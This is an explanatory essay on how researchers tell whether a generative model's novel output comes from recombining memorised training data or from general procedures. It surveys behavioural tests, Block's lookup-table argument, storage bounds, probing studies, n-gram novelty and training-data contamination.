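# How to tell which process a model uses when it produces something new: behavioural tests and inspection of internal computation

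## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A predictive model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of its data, or a missing piece, and that people then use to generate new data. Language models do this with text, and image and video generators do something comparable with pictures. Both kinds produce things that no training example contains. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out that both can also reproduce training samples exactly or almost exactly, and that a useful language model has to recall facts accurately while still composing sentences nobody has written before.

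When a model produces something new, it may have used recombination, which means joining, adapting or averaging stored pieces of its training examples. It may instead have used a general procedure, a computation that gives right answers across a class of inputs, including inputs unlike those in training. We often can't tell from the output alone which process the model used, where "process" means the computation that leads from input to output.

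### How a language model learns and writes

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Tokens need not match units of meaning. In GPT-3, the number 940 was one token but 941 was two, "9" and "41", which partly explains why such models struggled with long sums.

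The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that it holds at one layer and one position in the text is a hidden state. Attention heads, which are components inside each layer, carry information from one position to another: at the word "it", a head can draw on the earlier word that "it" refers to. Other components then transform each position's list separately. The weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that govern all these operations, and a large model has billions of them. After the last layer the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

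$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are no better than chance. At each position in the training text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. After billions of steps the predictions are good. Developers usually go on to train the model in other ways, for example on human rankings of its answers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes these later methods as mostly harnessing what the prediction stage has produced. Nobody specifies the model's process at any stage, and the error measure favours any weights that predict well, whatever process they use.

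To generate text, the program samples one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, even though the weights no longer change. A model may also write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its final answer, and those steps become part of its input.

### New output and the process behind it

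Philosophers of creativity distinguish a product from the process that made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) gives the example of Newton's calculus, which would count as creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because Newton did not copy it. The philosopher Margaret Boden also classifies creativity by process. Adding wings to a horse combines old ideas, Dickens's long string of adjectives for Scrooge explores what English grammar already allows, and Schoenberg changed the rules of music by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in one key. *Attributing Creativity* argues that anyone who calls a product creative is making a judgement about how it was made, even if they did not see it being made. With a predictive model, it may be possible to check that judgement.

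Whether a text is new does not show which process produced it. A model can produce new text by patching together partly overlapping or similar training passages, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes. It can also reproduce a training passage without recalling a stored copy. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counted a passage as memorised when a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Some of those passages were lists of rising numbers or repeated phrases. A model that has learned the pattern can continue such a list perfectly even if the list never occurred in training, so an exact match with the training data does not prove recall.

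Some questions, though, can only be answered by recall. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example that knowing LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. A general procedure is an alternative to recall only when one case carries information about another.

### Six candidate processes

The choice between "recombining" and "something more" is too coarse to test, and a small problem helps to split it up. A river flows east at 2 km/h until noon, then west at the same speed. A boat set adrift at 10:00 drifts 4 km east by noon and then 6 km west by 15:00, so it ends 2 km west of its starting point. Anyone who applies the familiar pattern of multiplying speed by total time gets 10 km east.

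Verbatim recall is the least general way to answer. If the problem and its solution are in the training data, a model can reproduce "2 km west" without using the numbers. If the current were changed to 3 km/h, a model relying on recall would give the old answer or fail.

A stored template is a fixed form with open slots that the model fills from the question, for instance "multiply the speed by the hours and go with the current". Its answers adjust to any change in the numbers but not to a change in the problem's structure. On the river problem, this template gives 10 km east.

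Researchers can measure how much a familiar form misleads current models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles so that the trick disappeared. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions correctly. Human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. The more strongly the models had memorised a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version. All nine ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the result concerns quick answers. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, adapted to most of the altered riddles.

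A model that answers by similarity compares the new case with many stored examples and gives the closest ones the most weight. On the river problem, the closest examples might include drifting boats and hikers who turn back halfway, and the answer would depend on which of these the wording resembles and how common each was in training. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for this process in GPT-J, an older model with public training data. They gave it 200 invented adjectives, such as "pepulative", and recorded whether it preferred a noun in *-ity* or in *-ness*. They also fitted two much simpler programs to real words from the same data, one that learned rules and one that compared each new word with stored ones.

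For adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, where English is regular, the rule and similarity programs matched GPT-J equally well. They differed only where usage varies. On adjectives in *-ous*, the best similarity program agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time and the best rule program 65.7%. On *-ive*, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tie on regular words matters more for the general question than similarity's small lead, because it means that rule-like behaviour alone is not evidence that a model uses rules.

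A model may also rely on a collection of rules of thumb that each work in many cases but not all. Google DeepMind gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions such as "child" need separate storage. For the river, two such rules might be "if the current turns, subtract one leg from the other" and "the boat ends up on the side of the longer leg". Together they correctly give 6 − 4 = 2 km west. If someone ties the boat up from 13:00 to 14:00, it finishes where it began, but rules based only on the time of the turn still put it 2 km west.

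A general procedure handles the stop as well. It divides the trip into stretches of constant velocity $v_i$ and duration $\Delta t_i$, counts east as positive, and adds up:

$$x = \sum_i v_i\,\Delta t_i = (+2)(2) + (-2)(3) = -2$$

The stop is one more stretch with $v = 0$, and any number of turns can follow.

The last candidate is tracking the state of the described situation. The model stores the boat's position and updates it as the description goes on, from 4 km east at noon to the starting point at 14:00 and 2 km west at 15:00. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) compares reading a story to keeping a ledger of facts, in which most entries carry over from one event to the next and an object's place depends on who is carrying it. Tracking is itself a general procedure, but if the model uses it, the noon position should also exist inside the model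 even when nobody asks for it. A model that waits for the question and then adds up all the stretches doesn't need to compute that position.

That difference occurs in real models. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then a question about one box. The models they examined gathered the relevant information in parallel once the question named a box, instead of updating the boxes' contents as they read the instructions. For removals, they relied on a shortcut, marking the object as gone from every box instead of from one box. The shortcut gives correct answers in the usual version of the test because no object appears twice.

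Tang and colleagues then wrote cases in which it should fail. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B still left the object out of its answer in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. The larger model performed almost perfectly on another new case, in which an object is taken out of one box and later put into a different one.

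### Why one right answer is not enough

The table below lists the predictions for the river problem and two variants. The recall row is for a model whose training data included the original problem. The template and rules of thumb are the ones described above.

| Process | Original | Current of 3 km/h | Boat tied up 13:00–14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | 2 km west | 2 km west, or no answer | 2 km west, or no answer |
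| Stored template | 10 km east | 15 km east | 10 km east, or 8 if it skips the stop |
| Similarity to examples | varies with the neighbours | varies with the neighbours | varies with the neighbours |
| Rules of thumb | 2 km west | 3 km west | 2 km west |
| General procedure | 2 km west | 3 km west | at the start |
| Tracking the state | 2 km west | 3 km west | at the start |

The answer "2 km west" on the original fits four of the rows. It also fits similarity if the nearest examples happen to involve turning back, and a template with slots for two legs would produce it too. A wrong answer is slightly more informative, because 10 km east suggests the one-current template. But a model that normally follows a sound procedure can also make mistakes. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that two systems may give similar outputs while relying on different internal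 computations. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous store, is an extreme example. Similarly, *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) notes that correct grammatical choices may reflect abstract rules or surface heuristics and memorised patterns.

A model can also use more than one process. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of a few objects after a long series of reshufflings. Some models learned to merge neighbouring reshufflings into larger ones, layer by layer. Others first computed whether the whole series amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which is easy to work out but only narrows down the answer, and then settled the rest by a similar merging. These models combine a heuristic, the even-or-odd check, with a procedure, the merging, on the same input. In some comparisons,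 changing only the order of the training data changed which method a model learned.

Memorised answers and general computation can also share machinery. In models that had memorised wrong answers from their training data, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts responsible for the memorised answers overlapped heavily with the parts that solve the task properly, and seemed to build on them. Memorising may even protect a general pattern. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of the penguin, which is unlike other birds. A model that stores it as an exception need not distort what it has learned about the rest. The mixture can also change from input to input. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of the same task relied on different mechanisms in some of the tasks it examined, but not all. Any question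 about which process a model uses therefore has to specify the inputs.

### Two routes to an answer

A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its training data. For the river problem, an investigator could search the training data for it, change the speed, add a second turn, tie up the boat, or ask where the boat was at 13:00. Each change separates some of the candidate processes, as the table shows for two of the changes.

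Inspection means reading or changing the model's weights or hidden states. An investigator might train a probe, a small classifier that reads information from hidden states, to find the boat's position at noon. They might also use activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a different run. Suppose the river turns at 11:00 instead of noon in the other run, so the boat ends 6 km west. If the replacement moves the model's answer from 2 km west to 6 km west, the model was using information about the turn carried by that hidden state.

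## Why the same outputs can come from different processes

A behavioural test can separate two processes only if they give different outputs on some input that the tester tries. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test of a fixed length just by looking up its replies. Block was writing about intelligence, but his example applies to any attempt to infer a process from outputs. One response to it includes a calculation of how much such a system would have to store.

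### A machine with a reply to everything

Block's target was the view that a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The argument against this view has four premises:

1. In an hour, a person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Some of those strings are conversations in which one side's remarks are all sensible. A very large team of programmers could in principle list every one of them, for instance by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
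3. A simple machine could use the list to converse. When a judge types sentence A, the machine picks out the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. It always has a sensible reply.
4. The machine isn't intelligent. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".

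If all four are true, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies also matters. Block calls this conclusion psychologism. It implies only that at least one process, looking everything up, doesn't qualify as intelligent. It doesn't require every intelligent system to work the way people do, so Martians who behaved like us but reasoned differently could still be intelligent.

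Most of the dispute has been about the fourth premise. Block defends it by pointing out that a programmer has already thought of every pun the machine makes. The machine resembles Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But Block thinks the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, because its processing would be just as simple.

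The fourth premise is unnecessary if we only want to know which process a system uses, because the first three already describe a system that converses as sensibly as a person for an hour while relying on verbatim recall throughout.

### Two objections about intelligence

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami follows Wittgenstein in holding that internal processes could be chaotic without making any difference to psychology.

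Block had already considered two ways the machine's conversation might fall short. If the programmers finished their list last year, the machine can't discuss this week's news. Block answers that a person who had been on a desert island couldn't either. And if the test runs past the planned hour, the machine has nothing left to say. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. How convincing these answers are depends on whether behaviour includes only what the machine does in the test or also what it would do if the test went on. Even if Ben-Yami is right about intelligence, the machine still looks things up, and a tester who stays within the hour won't discover this.

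McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects the fourth premise for another reason. Suppose someone writes a program that models a human mind, and an automatic tool then converts it into a table by working out all its replies in advance. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, nobody can simply assume that the table isn't. This may be right, but the table still looks up its answers during a conversation, and the reasoning happened earlier, when the tool built the table.

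### How soon a table runs out

The table would be too big to build in practice. Block assumes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them, which makes $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the table only has to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

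In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts this answer as a matter of logic, but asks what a test can establish about machines that could physically exist.

The first step goes from a sample of conversations to a general capacity. Suppose that a machine has the capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible inputs, and that it passes if it responds sensibly to at least three quarters of $k$ inputs drawn at random. A false positive is a machine that passes without having the capacity. Write $t_l$ for the first threshold and $t_s$ for the second. A standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound, then gives

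$$\Pr[\text{false positive}] < e^{-\mu\delta^2/2}, \qquad \mu = (1-t_l)\,k, \qquad \delta = 1 - \frac{1-t_s}{1-t_l}$$

With $t_l = 1/2$ and $t_s = 3/4$, $\mu$ is $k/2$ and $\delta$ is $1/2$, so the bound is $e^{-k/16}$. The chance of a false positive is below about 1 in 500 after 100 tests, below 1 in 100 million after 300, and below 1 in $10^{27}$ after 1,000. (Shieber prints 1 in $10^{10}$ for 300 tests, a smaller chance than the formula gives.) The calculation assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently and evenly from the whole space, which people don't do when they chat with a machine about whatever comes to mind.

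A stretch of conversation that carries $n$ bits of information could have gone about $2^n$ different ways. A table that covers at least half of them needs about $2^{n-1}$ entries, so a store of $S$ bits is too small once $n$ reaches roughly $\log_2 S$.

Shieber then sets an upper limit on $S$ by supposing the table fills the universe. The smallest length at which matter could hold information is about $10^{-35}$ metres, which allows $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any one place is smaller than $10^{79}$ cubic metres. The product is $10^{184}$ bits, which Shieber rounds up to $10^{200}$ to be safe. The logarithm of that is about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per letter, or five bits per word, so a table the size of the universe could cover only about 140 words of conversation, which take less than a minute to say.

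The result hardly depends on the exact estimate of the universe's capacity. A more modern estimate, $10^{120}$ bits, lowers the figure to about 80 words. Even if the original estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table could still cover only about 800 words.

### What size rules out in a language model

With a language model there is no need to measure the universe, because its developers know how much it can store. Take a model with $10^{12}$ parameters of 16 bits each:

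$$S = 1.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 S \approx 44 \text{ bits} \approx 9 \text{ words}$$

Even this estimate is generous, because it allows only one bit per stored reply. At 100 bits per reply, the model could store $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ entries, enough to cover prompts of up to about seven words. Users routinely type much longer prompts, so no current model can be a full table of replies.

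A model could still look up some answers. Five bits per word is an average, and people ask some long questions repeatedly. A model could store the answers to millions of those with plenty of room left. It could also store every answer in a narrow family of problems. For example, if a river's current turns once and has 20 possible speeds, and the boat's start, the turn and the finish all fall on whole hours, there are at most $20 \times 24^3 = 276{,}480$ problems. A table of their answers would take up a tiny fraction of the model.

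A tester can get round this by making the family of problems larger. Suppose the boat's trip has several stretches, each with one of ten velocities and one of ten durations. Each added stretch multiplies the number of problems by 100, so seven stretches give $10^{14}$ problems, which is more than the number of bits in the model. If the model solved three quarters of several hundred such problems, drawn at random, it could not be reading the answers from a table with one entry per problem.

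Block replied to arguments of this kind that anyone who adds to the behavioural definition a condition on what happens inside the system has already accepted psychologism. A defender of the definition might, for example, require an intelligent system to reply sensibly without an explosion of search, since the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described avoiding one as the task of intelligence. Block also found this condition ambiguous. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since the human mind might only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is sufficient, some version of the machine might qualify.

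Shieber largely accepts that the internal process matters. A limit on storage is an internal condition, but behaviour can reveal it, given a very weak assumption about physics. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone has to look inside a system to learn about its process. For language models, a known parameter count replaces the assumption about physics. This is also information about the inside, but it is very crude and settles only whether the model could have stored all its responses.

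The argument from size rules out verbatim recall as a general account of what models do, but it doesn't rule out compressed memory or the other candidates. Block suggested that a machine with human-like lapses could work with far fewer stored conversations plus some tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. ELIZA looked for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. One such template takes up a single line and covers an unlimited number of inputs. Answering by similarity also saves storage. A model that stores a million examples and answers from the nearest ones always has an answer, because every input has a nearest example, and longer questions don't require a bigger store.

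### What GPT-2 learned first

The remaining candidates can be hard to tell apart even when researchers watch a model learn. For example, a 2026 dispute concerns the old question of whether children first learn facts about individual words or patterns that hold for whole classes of words. "Give" and "sell" tend to go with a recipient ("to the public"), while "go" and "walk" tend to go with a place ("to the airport"). On an exemplar-first account, learners store what they have heard with each verb, and the classes emerge later. On an abstraction-first account, they learn the class pattern early and the peculiarities of each verb afterwards.

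Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, put this question to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, using 450 copies saved at different points in its training. They chose 35 verbs like "give" and 36 like "go", all of which take "to". They also chose two smaller classes that take "with", one of verbs like "speak" and "meet" and one of verbs like "spray" and "load". They gave the model real sentences that stopped just before the noun, recorded its probabilities for the next token, and averaged these to get one distribution per verb. To measure how far apart two verbs were, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

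$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(P)+H(Q)]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap.

For the "give" and "go" verbs, the model's predictions for the two classes separated about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a class began to diverge. For the two "with" classes, both changes began at the same time. Differences between individual examples never appeared before differences between classes. This was also true for two grammatical patterns: whether a verb needs an object, and how relative clauses work.

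Jian and Manning also checked whether simple storage could produce this order. They counted which words occurred near each verb in GPT-2's training text and computed the same distances from the counts. Unlike in GPT-2, individual verbs diverged first, and the classes became clear only with more data. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

### The same order from learners that only memorise

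Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tested that conclusion by building learners that cannot abstract. These learners keep a separate record for each verb, do not represent classes, and never use what they have observed about one verb to predict another.

The verb classes do exist in the data. The simulated language has 1,000 tokens and 71 verbs in two classes, and each verb prefers 50 tokens. Each verb shares some of these with all the other verbs and some with only the verbs in its class, and the rest are, as far as possible, unique to it.

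One learner has no noise at all. Its estimate for verb $v$ moves smoothly from a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens to the verb's true distribution $P_v$, as a number $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1:

$$\hat{P}_v = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{V} + \alpha\,P_v$$

This learner separated the classes first in 85% of 5,400 runs. Individual differences came first in 12%, and in the other 3% neither change was detectable. Most of the exceptions came from languages in which the classes differed only weakly.

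The explanation is that Houghton and Kapatsinski measure the two changes differently, using criteria taken from Jian and Manning's method. The class difference counts as present once at least 10% of the verbs are significantly closer to their own class than to the other one. This criterion compares ranks, so it can be met however small the distances are. Individual differences count as present only once the average distance within a class stays above an absolute threshold of 0.01 for three steps in a row.

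Early in learning, the noiseless learner's distance between two verbs $u$ and $v$ is approximately

$$D_{JS} \approx \frac{\alpha^2 V}{8} \sum_t \big(P_u(t) - P_v(t)\big)^2$$

As $\alpha$ grows, all the distances grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Suppose that verbs in the same class are 0.002 apart and verbs in different classes are 0.003 apart. The class difference can already be detected, but 0.002 is well below the threshold. Once $\alpha$ is 2.5 times as large, the distance within a class is about 0.0125, and the differences between individual verbs, which were there from the start, can be detected too.

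The other learner observes one token at a time, so chance affects it. Its estimate uses a smoothing parameter $k$, which acts as if the learner had already seen every token $k$ times with every verb:

$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens observed with the verb. Before any observation, each of the 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.1%. If $k$ is 0.01, a single observation raises the observed token's probability to 9.2%. If $k$ is 1, the probability rises only to 0.2%. With a low $k$, verbs therefore look very different as soon as each has occurred with a different token, long before any class pattern is visible. A high $k$ reduces the effect of these chance differences, so the shared pattern has time to build up.

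| $k$ | Classes separate first | Individual verbs diverge first | Both at once | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

The same memorising learner can produce either order, depending on how strongly it reacts to single observations. Jian and Manning's word counts were equivalent to one memoriser with one setting ($k = 0.5$), so its failure to match GPT-2 doesn't show that every memoriser would fail. The values in the table don't carry over directly to real text. When Houghton and Kapatsinski let some verbs occur much more often than others, the point where the order switches moved from about 0.5 to somewhere between 3 and 5.

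None of this shows that GPT-2 memorises, and Houghton and Kapatsinski say it may learn abstractions first. Their simulations also leave out one of Jian and Manning's tests, which tracked the probabilities of individual nouns. The probability of "airport", for example, rose and fell together across motion verbs for longer than across verbs of different classes. A noiseless memoriser would probably reproduce part of this pattern, because each noun's probability would rise for the verbs that favour it and fall for the rest, but it may not reproduce the timing.

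There is some reason to expect GPT-2 to behave like a learner with a high $k$. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite Kapatsinski's *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) for the finding that such models pool evidence across contexts. When a model has rarely seen a word in some context, it bases its estimate partly on other contexts, and it relies on them less when the context is common. This weakens the effect of single observations, much as smoothing does. They add that pooling needn't involve any explicit record of classes. But pooling does let information pass from one case to another, which neither of their simulated learners allows, so a model that pools is more than a pure memoriser in their sense.

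### Evidence that models hold both kinds of information

A sharper test of pure memorising is to give a model a word for which it has no relevant examples. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, did this with two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. They added two words to its vocabulary, here called "wug" and "wugs". The model never received their spellings, so it couldn't use the final "s". It was trained on pictures of one imaginary creature or several, with captions such as "Look at the wug". The captions were identical apart from the new word, so only the pictures showed which word was plural. Training changed only the new words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input and output.

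The model then had to choose between verb forms, as in "The tiny wug jumps" and "The tiny wug jump". Some sentences put up to three nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. Both versions chose correctly more often than chance in every condition, but did worse than with real nouns. The learners in Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations could not do this, because their only information about a word is what has occurred with it, and "wug" had never occurred with "jumps" or any other verb that showed its number.

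So these models don't keep a separate record for each word, but they may still rely on similarity. During training, the embedding of "wug" moved towards those of real singular nouns, and that of "wugs" towards those of real plurals. A model could get the verb right by treating each new word like its neighbours. Studdiford and Misra suggest that learning from examples and learning abstractions may not be very different. Before adding the new words, they located the model's number-agreement machinery with four methods, using only real nouns. Changing the hidden states in the same way later affected the verbs that followed "wug" and "wugs" too, with no significant difference between words learned from pictures and words learned from text. The model therefore applies this machinery, whatever it is, to new members of the category. The experiment covers one grammatical feature of English in two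 small models from the same family.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for both kinds of information directly in the hidden states of six language models. They used words such as "walk" that occur both as nouns and as verbs. For each word $i$ and class $c$ they averaged the hidden states, and then split the average $M$ into parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

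The overall mean is $\mu$. The word's contribution, $\alpha(i)$, is the same whether "walk" is a noun or a verb, and the class's contribution, $\beta(c)$, is the same for all verbs. The remainder, $\gamma(i,c)$, is specific to "walk" as a verb. If models built the meaning of "walk" as a verb only from a general "walk" and a general "verb", the remainder would be zero.

In the final layers, the remainder made up 10–24% of the total, compared with 66–85% for the word's own part and 4–8% for the class part. For nouns used as subjects or objects, the remainder was 5–9%. In both cases, it was close to zero at the input and grew through the layers as the model took in more of the sentence.

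The researchers removed the word's own part and the direction that all nouns or all verbs share, then trained a probe on the remainder. In the largest models, the probe distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90–94% accuracy and subjects from objects with 80–84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So the models represent a general difference between nouns and verbs, and also a version of that difference specific to each word. The probe shows that this information is present, but not whether the model uses it to choose its next word.

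In networks with the usual kind of nonlinear units, some word-specific structure arises from the way the networks compute, even when the data contain no exceptions to memorise. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no word-specific effects. Even on those languages, the nonlinear networks developed a small word-specific remainder, which was statistically detectable in 45% of runs at the largest size, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

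## Comparing the output with the training data

Anyone who has a model's training data can check how much of an output appears in it. One method compares only the texts, searching the data for word sequences from the output. Another, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if a given document had counted more or less during training. This method also needs the model's weights, so it is partly a form of inspection.

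### Searching for word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and a text's n-gram novelty is how far it consists of sequences that are absent from a reference corpus, or rare in it. Any fixed $n$ is arbitrary, because a large corpus contains nearly every common word pair and hardly any particular sequence of thirty words. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid choosing by using the longest sequence available. To estimate the probability of a token $w_i$, their program takes all the text before it and drops tokens from the front until the rest occurs somewhere in the corpus $D$. It then counts how often $w_i$ comes next:

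$$P(w_i) = \frac{C(w_k \dots w_i)}{C(w_k \dots w_{i-1})}$$

$$k = \min\{\, j \le i : C(w_j \dots w_{i-1}) > 0 \,\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in $D$, and $k$ is the position where the remaining context starts. If no context remains, the denominator is the number of tokens in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus consists of three sentences: "the boat drifted east until noon", "the boat drifted west until dark" and "the raft drifted west". A model then writes "the raft drifted east until noon".

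| Next word | Longest context found | Occurrences of the context | Followed by this word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | none | 16 | 3 | 3/16 |
| raft | the | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| drifted | the raft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| east | the raft drifted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| until | drifted east | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| noon | drifted east until | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The zero marks the join between "the raft drifted" and "drifted east until noon". Every new sentence produces at least one zero, because at some word it must leave the stored sequence that it has matched so far. An overall score therefore needs some way of handling zeros. One is to keep shortening the context until the word does follow it. "East" follows "drifted" in one case out of three, so the zero becomes 1/3. The perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities, is then

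$$\left(\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1\cdot 1\right)^{-1/6} = 48^{1/6} \approx 1.9$$

On average, each word was about as predictable as a choice between two equally likely options. The sentence is new, but joining two stored pieces is enough to produce it. A writer picturing a raft on a river could also have produced it.

Human writing also consists largely of familiar sequences. Liu and colleagues applied their formula to human-written documents, after removing text that overlapped heavily with them from the corpus. The formula gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases. Familiar sequences in a model's output are therefore weak evidence of copying unless they are longer or more common than in comparable human text.

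### Tracing answers to an open corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that runs this kind of search on answers from the OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops these models, publishes their training data, which contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest spans of an answer that occur word for word in the data and keeps the least likely ones, judged by how common their words are. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each span and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

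In a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. It also found a verbatim match in the training data for one step of a correct solution to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. But this calculation looks the same in every problem that needs it, so a model that worked it out would write the same line. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

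### Novel wording and creative wording

Some researchers have used n-gram novelty to measure creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues tested this measure in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) by asking 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely. Half of the main set came from the *New Yorker*, and two OLMo models wrote the other half. A small follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The writers made 8,618 annotations, recording whether an expression made sense on its own, whether it fitted its context and whether it seemed original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions.

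Expressions with more novel wording were more likely to be creative, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in log perplexity. But about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty did not count as creative. Creative expressions were rare in every group, so most of any group would have failed, but the result still shows that the score is a poor guide to whether a particular phrase is creative. A quarter of the creative expressions also had below-average novelty. For example, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" uses ordinary word sequences, but a writer praised it for foreshadowing later events in the story.

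Saakyan and colleagues found that the more novel an expression from the OLMo models was, the less likely it was to fit its context. They found no such effect in the human passages. Random words would have higher n-gram novelty than any of these texts, so a high score doesn't indicate a more general process and is sometimes the result of a mistake.

### What a search for strings misses

A text can keep its content but lose nearly all its matching strings, as computer code can when its variables are renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the source of code fragments longer than 15 tokens after such renaming. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain also appear in many unrelated programs.

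Translation removes even more of the overlap. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small models on Arabic versions of test questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All four then did better on the English originals. Mistral-7B's score, for example, rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. A search for the English questions in the added Arabic data would have found almost nothing.

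Two problems can also share a solution without either being a version of the other. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its main training data. To find candidates, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. Another model then checked the closest candidates. They found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in a set from the competitive programming site CodeForces. The best standard filter for leaked test questions would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

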